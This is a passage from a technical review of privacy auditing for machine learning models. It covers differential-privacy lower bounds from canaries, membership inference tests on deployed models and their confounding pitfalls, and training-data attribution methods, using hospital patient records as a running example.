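The average precision hides very poor results on some models. For the regularised models, the false positive rate averaged 0.033% with a standard deviation of 0.466%, so a few models produced far more false flags than the rest. If we apply the formula to the average rates, which amounts to pooling the flags from all the models, only about 6% of the flags are correct. A version of LiRA that uses one shared variance for all records was steadier, with about three quarters of its flags correct on the same calculation. An auditor who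 knows which records were randomly included can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold on the target model itself, as long as they measure the error rates on other records.

Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the experiment 12 times with different random seeds. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one repetition but only 367 in all of them. The ranking of images by exposure was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between repetitions. Of the 500 most exposed images in one repetition, about 330 were also in the top 500 of another. A hospital could reasonably use such a ranking to decide which patients need extra protection, but the ranking would be weak evidence that a model had trained on a particular patient's record.

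### Turning counts into a bound on ε

An auditor can rearrange the limit that DP sets on a test's true positive rate to get a lower bound on ε from the test's results:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

Suppose an auditor trains 2,000 models with the developer's program and includes a chosen record in 1,000 of them. A test flags 200 of the models trained on the record and 20 of the other 1,000. If δ is negligible, these rates of 20% and 2% give ε ≥ ln 10, or about 2.3.

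Chance could have produced part of that difference. Exact 95% confidence intervals put the true positive rate at no less than 17.6% and the false positive rate at no more than 3.1%, which gives a lower bound on ε of only about 1.7. This would be strong evidence of an error if the developer had claimed ε = 1. It would not establish a violation if the claim had been ε = 2, even though the naive figure is above 2.

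The number of models also limits the lower bound on ε that an audit can establish. With 2,000 models, even a perfect test (1,000 correct flags and no false ones) would give a bound of about 5.6 after accounting for confidence intervals. This method therefore cannot disprove a claim of ε = 8 with that many models, even if the program publishes its training data.

The auditor can choose a record that is easy to detect, called a *canary*, because the guarantee must hold for every possible record. A common choice is an image with a wrong label, which a model can predict only by memorising it. In one experiment in *Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026), a test with a 5% false positive rate detected every mislabelled image that a non-private classifier had trained on, but only 6% of the ordinary training images. Canary results are therefore useful for checking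 a worst-case guarantee, but they greatly overstate a typical patient's exposure.

### Auditing with a single training run

Training a model thousands of times is usually out of the question. Even for a small image classifier, Dagréou and colleagues needed about 170 hours on a graphics processor to design one canary and test it over 1,288 training runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski proposed a much cheaper method in 2023, which inserts many canaries into the same run. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, set out its steps:

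1. Prepare a set of canaries, often 1,000 or more, and include a random half of them in the training data.
2. Train the model once, and compute a score for every canary.
3. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were left out, and make no guess about the rest.
4. Count the correct guesses.

Canaries in the same model can affect each other's scores, which can bias a simple comparison of rates, so the method relies on a theorem. Under ε-DP, the probability of guessing a fair coin correctly is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Steinke and colleagues proved that, apart from a small correction for δ, the probability of getting at least a given number of r guesses right is no higher than the probability of getting at least that many heads in r tosses of a coin with that bias. The auditor rules out every ε for which getting at least as many correct guesses as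 observed would have a probability below 5%. For example, 90 correct guesses out of 100 give a lower bound on ε of about 1.6.

Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri later proposed a variant with paired canaries. The developer includes one canary from each pair, and the auditor guesses which one. The auditor then compares the result with a whole trade-off curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, which often gives a higher bound.

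An auditor learns less from one training run than from thousands. On a non-private classifier, Dagréou and colleagues identified 72% of members at a 5% false positive rate with a single canary and many runs, but 31% with 1,000 canaries and one run. The single-run audit took only 1.3 hours, including the time to design the canaries.

Many researchers have recently tried to design better canaries for auditors who see only the finished model. Boglioni and colleagues start from ordinary images and repeatedly adjust their pixels. Each time, they train a small non-private model and change the pixels so that the model does well on the canaries it trained on and badly on the others. The resulting canaries also work on larger models trained with DP-SGD. A simpler method suggested by a reviewer, picking images that produce very large gradients, did even better on CIFAR-10 but worse on two other datasets.

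Dagréou and colleagues try to stop canaries from interfering with each other. If two canaries are similar, including one in training also lowers the model's loss on the other, which makes the scores harder to interpret. Their method therefore favours canaries that the model represents in very different ways. On a non-private classifier, the method raised the share of members found from 11% to 31%. Designing the canaries took 1.2 hours, compared with 96 to 120 hours for Boglioni and colleagues' method.

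The table shows the average lower bounds both teams obtained for models trained with DP-SGD. The ranges for Boglioni and colleagues cover four image datasets, two auditing methods, and models trained from scratch or fine-tuned.

| Claimed ε | Boglioni and colleagues | Dagréou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | not tested | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.36–1.48 | not tested |
| 6 | 0.27–1.37 | not tested |
| 4 | 0.14–1.40 | 0.21 |
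| 2 | 0.05–0.52 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.13 |

Better canaries clearly help at the larger budgets. Dagréou and colleagues obtained a bound of only 0.21 with ordinary images at a claimed ε of 10. But even the best bounds are far below the claimed values, and at ε = 1 there is almost nothing to detect.

Liu, Boglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference*, improve the score instead of the canaries. They train a second model to predict the score an image would get if the audited model had not trained on it. This serves some of the same purpose as LiRA's reference models with a fraction of the computation. The resulting bounds were higher in most of their tests, though the highest average was only about 0.5.

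The bound is sensitive to the number of guesses, so a reader should ask how the auditor chose it. Liu and colleagues, following earlier studies, tried many values and reported the highest bound from each run. The highest of many 95% bounds is not itself a 95% bound. Reporting it may be acceptable when comparing methods, but an auditor who wants to accuse a developer of an error should fix the number of guesses beforehand or correct for the search.

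### Gaussian bounds for an auditor who sees the training

An auditor can get much closer to the claimed ε by observing the noisy gradient at every step, as the standard privacy calculation assumes an attacker can. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this access in a one-run audit. Each canary is an artificial gradient that affects a single model parameter. Its score is the sum of the noisy gradients for that parameter over all T steps, divided by √T.

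Earlier methods reduce each score to a guess and thereby throw information away. Agrawal and colleagues instead use the distribution of the scores. If we set the clipping limit to 1, and write q for the sampling probability and σ for the noise multiplier as before, then

$$\text{canary absent: } \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad \text{canary present: approximately } \mathcal N\big(q\sqrt T,\;\sigma^2+q(1-q)\big).$$

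In their CIFAR-10 experiment, T was 2,500, q about 0.082 and σ about 2.62, so the two curves lie roughly 1.6 standard deviations apart, close to the μ of 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues calculated for a classifier with ε = 8. The auditor estimates both curves from the canaries' scores, allows for uncertainty in the curves' means and variances, and reports the smallest ε consistent with the estimates.

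At a claimed ε of 8, this gave a lower bound of 6.65, compared with 4.70 for the method of Mahloujifar and colleagues and 3.33 for that of Steinke and colleagues. The improvement depends on the extra assumption that the scores follow normal curves. With δ = 10⁻⁵, ε depends on events so rare that a few thousand canaries will almost never produce one, so the auditor has to infer their probability from the curves. Agrawal and colleagues show that the curves fit well in their experiments, but the scores from a faulty program might have a different shape, and the bound could then be wrong.

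### What an audited ε can prove

If the lower bound is above the claimed ε, something is wrong, subject to the confidence level and any assumption about the scores. The fault may be in the code, the settings given to the accountant, or the mathematical analysis. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by introducing three errors into a program with a claimed ε of 8.

| Error | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' method | Mahloujifar and colleagues' method | Agrawal and colleagues' method |
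|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps as in the calculation | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the sampling rate in the calculation | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The Gaussian audit detected all three errors, Mahloujifar and colleagues' method detected two, and Steinke and colleagues' method detected none. The last method could not have disproved a claim of 8 with 5,000 canaries, because even 5,000 correct guesses would give a bound of only about 7.4. Before commissioning an audit, a hospital should ask for the highest bound the audit could produce.

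A lower bound below the claimed ε does not show whether the claim is true. When the program ran twice as many steps as it should have, two of the three methods gave bounds well below 8, although the true ε was 12.1. The problem is worse for auditors who see only the finished model. Dagréou and colleagues obtained an average bound of 0.98 for models trained at ε = 10, so a typical audit would not have exposed a developer who falsely claimed ε = 1 for those models.

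For the same reason, an audited ε reflects only the privacy loss that one auditor detected with particular canaries and a particular level of access, and is not an estimate of the true ε. For example, a vendor that claims ε = 8 might commission an audit that gives 0.7, but it would be wrong to advertise 0.7 as the "real" privacy loss, because a better audit of the same model could give a higher figure.

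Agrawal and colleagues modelled their three errors on documented failures. In one, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) audited an open-source implementation of a private training algorithm and showed that it did not satisfy its stated guarantee. More recently, Wang, Cui and colleagues traced extra leakage to the division by batch size in DP-SGD programs. The standard analysis did not account for this leakage, so a developer could have implemented the algorithm as intended and still published an ε that was too low.

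## Testing a deployed model from outside

Most people who want to know whether a model was trained on their records can't ask the developer to choose at random which records to include. The model is already trained, its training data are usually secret, and nobody outside the company can retrain it. An outsider can still compute a score, such as the model's loss, for some records known to be in the training data and others known not to be. If the score separates the two groups well, it seems reasonable to apply it to a record whose presence in the training data is disputed.

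Even and colleagues treat such a comparison like the evaluation of a drug. Training on a record is the treatment and the record's score is the outcome, so each record has two potential scores, one if the model was trained on it and one if it wasn't.

Retraining the model many times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include one record, is a randomised trial. Tossing coins for many records in a single run is a trial with *interference*. In a vaccine trial, vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Similarly, including Ben's record can lower the model's loss on Alice's. The coin tosses keep the comparison fair on average, but the scores depend on each other, so testing more records may not make the result more precise. A proof by Even and colleagues shows that more records do improve precision if training is stable enough. Roughly, this means that replacing one record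 changes the model's expected loss by much less than 1/√n, where n is the number of records tested, and barely changes its loss on the other training records. In their simulations, one run and many runs gave the same area under the curve (AUC).

Testing a finished model is an observational study. Interference is still present, and there is also *confounding*, because nobody randomised which records went in.

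### When members and non-members differ in other ways

Outsiders often choose documents from before the training cutoff as members and later documents as non-members. The later ones mention newer events and differ in topic and style, so the model may have a higher loss on them even if it memorised nothing. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same output has ε = 0. But if the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, a tester can guess membership from the vocabulary alone, and a naive auditor would wrongly conclude that the program leaks.

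A simple way to detect the problem is to train a classifier to tell members from non-members using only the records, without consulting the model. If the classifier succeeds, the comparison is unfair. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied this check to recent benchmarks for membership tests on text and images, and found severe differences between the two groups in most of them.

Even and colleagues correct for such differences with propensity weights, much as a medical researcher would. Here the propensity π̂(x) is the estimated probability that a record in the test sample is a member, given its features x. With n₁ members, the corrected difference in average scores is

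$$\hat\tau=\frac1{n_1}\sum_{\text{members}}Y_i-\frac1{n_1}\sum_{\text{non-members}}\frac{\hat\pi(X_i)}{1-\hat\pi(X_i)}\,Y_i .$$

Members keep a weight of one, and non-members count for more if they look like members. The same weights give a corrected AUC.

In one experiment, 90% of the members were clean CIFAR-10 images and 10% had added noise, while the non-members had the opposite mix. If the groups are equally large, a clean image has a 0.9 probability of being a member (its propensity), so a clean non-member gets a weight of 9 and a noisy one a weight of 1/9. Suppose the model's loss is 0.2 on every clean image and 1.0 on every noisy one, regardless of training. The average loss is then 0.28 for members and 0.92 for non-members, which looks like strong memorisation. After weighting, the non-members' average is also 0.28.

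As with drug estimates, the correction requires overlap, meaning that every kind of record found among the members must have some chance of appearing among the non-members. The features must also capture every difference between the groups that affects the score.

The table shows AUCs from four experiments in which Even and colleagues could also compute a fair baseline by using non-members from the same source as the members.

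| Model | Uncorrected | Corrected | Fair baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, simulated data | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Regression with DP-SGD, simulated data | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned language model, Pythia-70m | above 0.95 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper's appendix gives 0.75 and 0.66 instead of 0.72 and 0.63. The language model was fine-tuned on half of the Biden White House's press statement titles. The unfair comparison used titles from Trump's second term as non-members, and the fair one used the other half of the Biden titles. In the ridge regression, the correction removed only about two thirds of the bias. The correction removed all of the bias when it used the true propensities, which an outsider never has.

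The DP-SGD regression satisfied (0.602, 0.01)-DP. The uncorrected curve of true against false positive rates rose above the limit set by this guarantee, while the corrected curve stayed below it. An outsider who trusted the uncorrected curve would have wrongly accused the developer of breaking the guarantee. The AUC alone would not have revealed the mistake, because the guarantee allows an AUC of up to about 0.65.

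Even and colleagues also tested Pythia-12b, a larger language model, on six text collections. The correction removed most of the signal for arXiv papers, PubMed Central papers and GitHub code, where the groups differed most, but had little effect for Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages. This time they had no fair baseline, and the samples were small. The GitHub collection had 268 non-members, most of which were used to estimate the propensities. The result shows that the original evidence of memorisation was poor, but only weakly suggests that the model memorised nothing.

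### When few non-members resemble the members

Cebere and colleagues use propensities to obtain a lower bound on ε for a finished model. One of their methods treats the difference between members and non-members as a separate leak and subtracts it from the total leakage. The other judges each guess against the record's propensity. If a document's topic alone makes it 90% likely to be a member, a tester can be right about it up to 96% of the time under ε = 1, so a correct guess is little evidence of leakage. The subtraction method can give a very low bound when the two groups differ a lot, and neither method can detect leakage unless the groups overlap.

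Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, try to predict the missing scores instead. They use the available non-members to learn how the score depends on a record's content, then predict the scores that the members would have had without training. Since this may mean extrapolating to unfamiliar content, they first rehearse it on non-members:

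1. Set aside the non-members that most resemble members.
2. Predict their scores from the other non-members.
3. Measure how much the prediction errors inflate the estimated leakage.
4. Repeat this for several degrees of difference, and extend the trend to the actual difference between members and non-members.
5. Subtract the expected error from the estimate.

In the experiments, this method gave more stable estimates than earlier ones. But a developer could reasonably object that nobody knows whether the trend continues beyond the records used to measure it.

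### A clear average and an uncertain individual

All these corrections concern averages over many records. According to Even and colleagues, the effect on an individual record can't be identified because one of its two potential scores is always missing.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) show how large the gap between the average and the individual can be. They used OLMo 2 1B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data and data order are public. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training with the same data in the same order, but inserted one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the resulting model with the institute's original, which was not trained on any of the inserted documents.

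Training on a document once raised its log-likelihood by an average of 0.022 per token relative to its partner, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. Yet at a false positive rate of 1%, a test based on the partner found only 3.8% of members. The difference between partners had a standard deviation of 0.031 across pairs, which is larger than the average effect. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the detection rate to 8.8%, and adding a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4%.

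A real outsider has no such twin. Tests that used no second model had AUCs below 0.57. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked almost as well as the twin, but only someone who knows the training data can train one.

Repetition makes papers easier to detect. The test found 79% of the papers that the team inserted eight times, at a 1% false positive rate, though this figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

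Combining documents also helps, because random differences partly cancel out. With the twin, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Thirteen patients of one clinic might therefore be able to show together that a model trained on the clinic's notes, even if none of them could show alone that it trained on their own.

That would require closely matched non-members. In the experiment, arXiv papers that the team had never inserted still gained 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This spillover, a form of interference, was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting an arXiv paper. When the team compared 13 of these papers with posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. A larger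 collection would not have helped, because this error doesn't average out.

An average success rate that looks harmless can also hide a few people who are badly exposed. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) cites a study of Netflix data that re-identified only 2 of 50 targeted people with very high confidence, and one of online course data that re-identified 3 of 135. For the same reason, a low AUC doesn't show that Alice's own record is undetectable.

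### The false positive rate for one record

Suppose Alice's lawyer tells a court that a test flagged her record. The court would want to know how often the test would flag her record even if the model had not trained on it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can answer this, because it would require training the model repeatedly without her record. Outsiders don't have the training data or the exact procedure, and they usually don't have the money.

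A membership test's false positive rate on other people's records may not match its rate on the record in question. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the loss on one record is 0 in half of all models that never trained on it and 1 in the rest, while the loss on every other non-member is 1. A test that labels a record a member when its loss is below 0.5 would have a measured false positive rate of zero on the other records, but the true rate for that one record is 50%.

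They also reject two attempts to find better comparisons. One compares documents from just before the training cutoff with documents from just after it, which are much more alike. However, the stated cutoff may be inaccurate, and a developer may have collected some sources long before it, in which case none of the supposed members from those sources were in the data. The approach also doesn't work for older documents.

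The other attempt compares a published text with unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer removes all the Harry Potter books from the training data but keeps the reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about them. The model will still assign the published text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne. Publication changed the rest of the web, so the two versions are no longer comparable. A published case report about Alice could have the same effect if other doctors discussed it.

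The argument is strongest for models with secret training data. For an open model such as OLMo 2, a well-funded outsider could retrain without the disputed record and estimate the rate directly. The correction by Even and colleagues doesn't refute the argument, because it estimates a test's average error rate for records similar to known members. That average is useful for judging the test, but the test could still often be wrong on Alice's record.

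### Close copies of a record

Retraining can also mislead if the tester overlooks similar records. News agencies syndicate articles, and websites copy each other, so a model may have trained on a close copy of a text but not on the text itself. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between training data that contains only the exact record, only close copies of it, both, or neither. A standard test compares models that trained on the exact record with models that trained on neither the record nor a close copy.

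Researchers fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model many times on news articles. They set the threshold for LiRA, a membership test, so that it flagged 1% of articles when no copies were in the training data. When the training data contained close copies of an article but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of such articles.

Standard deduplication software didn't fix this. The team removed copies above a similarity of 0.8 and retrained the model, but less similar copies remained. Because of them, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% still flagged 92–99% of articles that weren't in the training data. Shared wording was the main cause, since paraphrases with almost no phrases in common raised the false positive rate only to 10%.

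A stricter threshold can bring the error rate back down, but it can also make the test miss many more members. In one test on the news articles, it cut the worst-case false positive rate from 88% to 5%, but the share of members found among articles without copies in the data fell from 34% to zero.

The same scores are good evidence for the weaker claim that a model trained on a text or something very close to it. They distinguished models trained on close copies of a text from models trained on neither the text nor a close copy, with an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting only the weaker claim unless the auditor can rule out copies.

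How much this matters to Alice depends on whose records contain the copies. Doctors often paste earlier notes into later ones, so a copy may be in another of her own notes. A flag is then still correct if the question is whether the model trained on any of her data. But if her discharge note follows a template that the hospital used for hundreds of patients, a flag may not be evidence that the model trained on her data.

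### Random marks placed before release

Zhang and colleagues describe a way to get a valid false positive rate without retraining anything. The owner of a text draws a random string from a list of N candidates and inserts it before publication, for example in the hidden code of a web page. Later, the owner computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the model never trained on the chosen string, that string is no different from the others, so the probability that it ranks among the first k is at most

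$$\text{FPR}\le \frac{k}{N}.$$

Suppose Alice drew one of 10,000 possible strings and put it in a blog post about her illness, and that string ranks 40th. The probability of ranking that high by chance is at most 0.4%. This bound holds however the developer trained the model, because the randomness comes from Alice's draw. It requires that the draw be truly random and that nobody copy the string or react to it, so a meaningless hidden string works better than a memorable phrase.

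The method can't help with texts that are already public. The tester also needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the mark has to survive the developer's data cleaning. A string that the model saw only once may have little effect on it, so an ordinary rank doesn't show that the developer left the post out of the training data. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops marks that human readers should not notice, and it aims to control the false positive rate well enough for the evidence to stand up in court.

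A hospital could put the same random code in all of a patient's notes before sharing them, so that the test would apply to the patient and not to a single note. But the code would also link the notes to each other, which creates a new privacy risk.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. *Watermarking* spreads the random signal over a whole text by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen set of words. Extraction needs no preparation. If a model reproduces a long and unpredictable passage from a short prompt, coincidence is an implausible explanation, though the model may still have learned the passage from a close copy. Even and colleagues object that marks must be added in advance and that extraction is much harder than detecting membership, so they still see a need for better tests of finished models.

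### Does membership reveal anything?

Some researchers doubt that membership tests threaten privacy even when they work. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, considers an attacker who knows a few facts about a neighbour, such as age and postcode, and who finds that a matching record was in the training data. Unless the data cover the whole population, the record may belong to someone else who shares those facts, so the neighbour can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data do cover everyone, membership is not a secret, and the attacker could learn a diagnosis only if all the matching records shared it.

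Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, add further conditions. The attack must work with reasonable resources on a model that is accurate and doesn't overfit. When one candidate in ten is a member, at least 95% of the records it flags must be members, which requires a true positive rate at least 171 times the false positive rate. They conclude that existing attacks on classifiers are weak threats under realistic conditions, and that developers who rely on these attacks may sacrifice accuracy for unnecessary protection.

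The conditions on reliability are a good reason not to read too much into a flag. The argument about deniability is weaker. It assumes the attacker knows only a few characteristics, but an insurer or a former employer might hold Alice's entire discharge note, which would match few other patients. It also treats anything short of certainty as deniable, although an insurer might act on a much smaller change in its beliefs.

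Both reviews also concede an exception. If everyone in the training data has the same disease, membership reveals the disease. Jebreel and colleagues give HIV, cancer and addiction treatment as examples. This holds even if the data aren't exhaustive. If a model was trained on a random tenth of an addiction clinic's patients, learning that someone was in the training data still reveals that they attended the clinic. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the attack, tested it on hospital discharge records because membership in them is sensitive.

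Membership in Cosmos would reveal little about Alice except that she had been a patient somewhere in a very large network. If an addiction clinic fine-tuned a model on its own notes, membership in that training data would reveal that she had been a patient at the clinic. Even a false positive could harm someone who had never been there.

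## Measuring what a record changed in the model

A membership test may show that a model trained on Alice's record, but not what the model learned from it. The direct way to find out is *leave-one-out retraining*. The developer trains repeatedly on the full dataset D, trains repeatedly on the same data without her record, and compares the outputs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of record i on a query as

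$$\text{infl}(i,\text{query})=\Pr[\text{correct on query}\mid D]-\Pr[\text{correct on query}\mid D\text{ without }i].$$

The memorisation score is the influence of a record on itself.

This is feasible for one record and a small model. A hundred training runs with the record and a hundred without it give a standard error of at most 0.07. But each further record needs its own set of runs, so scoring all 50,000 images in a standard dataset this way would take millions of runs.

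### Training on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang get round this by using every run for every record. They train thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. Any given record is then in about 70% of the training sets, and its score is the difference between the two groups of models:

$$\widehat{\text{mem}}_i=\text{share correct on } i \text{ among models trained with } i\;-\;\text{share correct on } i \text{ among the others}.$$

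Suppose a hospital trains 2,000 models in this way to predict whether patients will be readmitted. Alice's record is in the training sets of 1,400 models, and 1,260 of them (90%) predict her outcome correctly. Of the 600 models trained without her record, 180 (30%) predict it correctly. Her memorisation score is the difference between these rates, 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.02.

The same models can be used to estimate her record's influence on the prediction about Ben. If 55% of the models trained with her record are right about Ben, and 52% of those trained without it, the estimated influence is 0.03. The standard error is 0.024, so the true influence could easily be zero. LiRA uses the same design, so an auditor who has already trained reference models for it can calculate all these scores without training more.

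In ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,462 test images that depended strongly on at least one memorised training image, and 1,298 of these depended strongly on only one. When the influence was above 0.4, the two images were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

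On the image dataset CIFAR-100, retraining only the last layer of the network was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 images with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. Most of the memorisation had already happened in the earlier layers, so a low score from a last-layer method is poor evidence that a record had little effect.

### Near copies and shared credit

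The subset method compares models trained on less data than the deployed model, which can change the result when records resemble each other. Suppose the data contain a near copy of Alice's record, and that models predict her outcome correctly 90% of the time if they trained on at least one of the two records and 30% of the time if they trained on neither. Removing only her record from the full data leaves the copy in place, so the leave-one-out effect is zero. Random 70% subsets omit the copy 30% of the time, and in those cases including her record raises accuracy from 30% to 90%, so the memorisation score is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

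A *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, gives yet another answer. It averages the effect of adding a record over subsets of every size:

$$\phi_i=\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\;\mathbb E_{|S|=k,\;i\notin S}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where v(S) is the model's performance after training on subset S. In this example, each version of the record gets 0.3, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 0.6. (Feldman and Zhang describe their score as close to a Shapley value when the subsets contain half the data. An average that gives every subset equal weight is in fact a Banzhaf value. A Shapley value gives every subset *size* equal weight, so very small subsets count for much more.)

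Shapley values are a sensible way to divide a payment among people who supplied similar data, but they don't show whether the model would differ without Alice's record. If the near copy is another of her own notes, the auditor should remove both at once, which has an effect of 0.6.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Most attribution methods for large models avoid retraining. The oldest, the *influence function*, comes from robust statistics. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, it estimates how the model would respond to an infinitesimal change in one record's weight. Extending that rate of change to complete removal gives

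$$m(\text{without } i)-m(\text{with } i)\;\approx\;\frac1N\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i ,$$

where m is the output of interest, N the number of records and ℓᵢ the model's loss on record i. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ gives the direction in which the parameters would drift without the record. The matrix H is the curvature of the average loss over all N records, which measures how firmly the data hold the parameters in place. The query's gradient ∇m converts the drift into a change in the output.

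The three treated patients in the first example spent 8, 10 and 2 days in hospital. Their average, 6.67 days, can serve as the "model". It minimises half the squared error, which has a curvature of 1. Alice's gradient is 6.67 − 8 = −1.33, so the formula predicts that removing her changes the average by −1.33/3 = −0.44 days. The true change is −0.67 days. The estimate is (N − 1)/N times the true change, so the error is large for three patients but negligible for a thousand.

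The approximation is less reliable for neural networks. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions under which its error should be small: the loss is strictly convex, the curvature matrix H is positive definite, and training has converged. Language models typically meet none of these. Inverting H exactly is also impossible for a model with billions of parameters, so practical versions approximate the inverse.

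TRAK, a method from 2023, compresses each gradient into a much shorter vector φ by random projection. Its score is essentially

$$\varphi_{\text{query}}^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\varphi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

averaged over several trained models. Φ contains the compressed gradients of all training records, and Φᵀ Φ takes the place of the curvature. The probability that the model gives to record i's correct label is pᵢ, so records that it fits with confidence get low scores.

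Other methods follow the path of training. TracIn adds up, over saved checkpoints θₜ with learning rates ηₜ, the products ηₜ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)·∇ℓ_query(θₜ). If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on Alice's record also lowers the loss on the query. TracIn ignores the way an early step changes all the later ones. *Unrolled differentiation* includes this by carrying forward a running total r of the record's effect on the parameters:

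$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t).$$

B is the batch size, Hₜ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and δₜ is 1 if the batch contains the record and 0 otherwise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that unrolled differentiation tends to work better than influence functions but needs more computing resources.

All of these methods require the training data. They differ in what else they require and in the comparison they approximate.

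| Method | Also requires | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Many runs for each record | Full data with and without the record |
| Random subsets | Thousands of runs in total | Smaller datasets with and without the record |
| Shapley value | Runs on subsets of every size | Average over datasets of every size |
| Influence function | Final parameters | Slightly less weight on the record, near the final model |
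| TRAK | Parameters of several models | A simplified, linear version of the model with and without the record |
| TracIn | Saved checkpoints | Direct effect of the steps that used the record |
| Unrolled differentiation | Every step of the run | The same run with slightly less weight on the record |

An outsider rarely has a commercial model's parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tried training a substitute model on the same data and computing attribution scores from it. The scores were good approximations only if the substitute belonged to the same family of architectures as the real model, though its size could differ. Being able to query the real model did not make up for using the wrong family.

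Zhang, Deng and colleagues also found that completely untrained models give informative scores, which they present as a way to save computing time. But an untrained network has learned nothing from any record, so its scores can only reflect how similar a record is to the query. A high gradient score for Alice's record may likewise reflect similarity, so it isn't enough to show that her record changed the deployed model.

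### Scores that change from run to run

Gradient scores also depend on the random choices made in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits with different random seeds and checked whether each method selected the same influential records every time. They measured consistency by dividing the number of records that two selections share by the number that appear in at least one of them. The averages come from their conference poster. The last column converts each average into the number of records that two selections of 100 would share.

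| Method | Consistency | Shared records out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.564 | 72 |
| Influence function | 0.567 | 72 |
| TRAK | 0.736 | 85 |
| f-INE | 0.938 | 97 |

In another test, two images swapped places in the training order and nothing else changed. The influence-function score of one image fell from 8.65 to 3.42, while its f-INE score fell only from 2.76 to 2.44.

Consistency is desirable for questions about the training procedure, such as whether to delete a record before the next run. It is less clearly desirable for questions about one deployed model, because if the order of the data affects how much a model retains, a score that changes with the order may be correct for each model. A method that always returned the same arbitrary ranking would also be perfectly consistent.

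*Distributional attribution*, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, accounts for randomness in training by estimating how removing a record shifts the distribution of outputs across training runs. The analyst trains several models, uses unrolled differentiation or influence functions to predict how each one's output would change without the record, and compares the two sets of outputs. The analyst can compare their averages, their variances or the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far one distribution must move to match the other.

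This helps explain why earlier work found almost no correlation between influence functions and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that individual runs are too noisy for the comparison. When they averaged over many seeds, the predicted and actual effects correlated very well. Suppose removing Alice's record shifts a predicted risk by 0.01 on average, and the prediction varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting the shift 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 1,600 runs with her record and as many without it.

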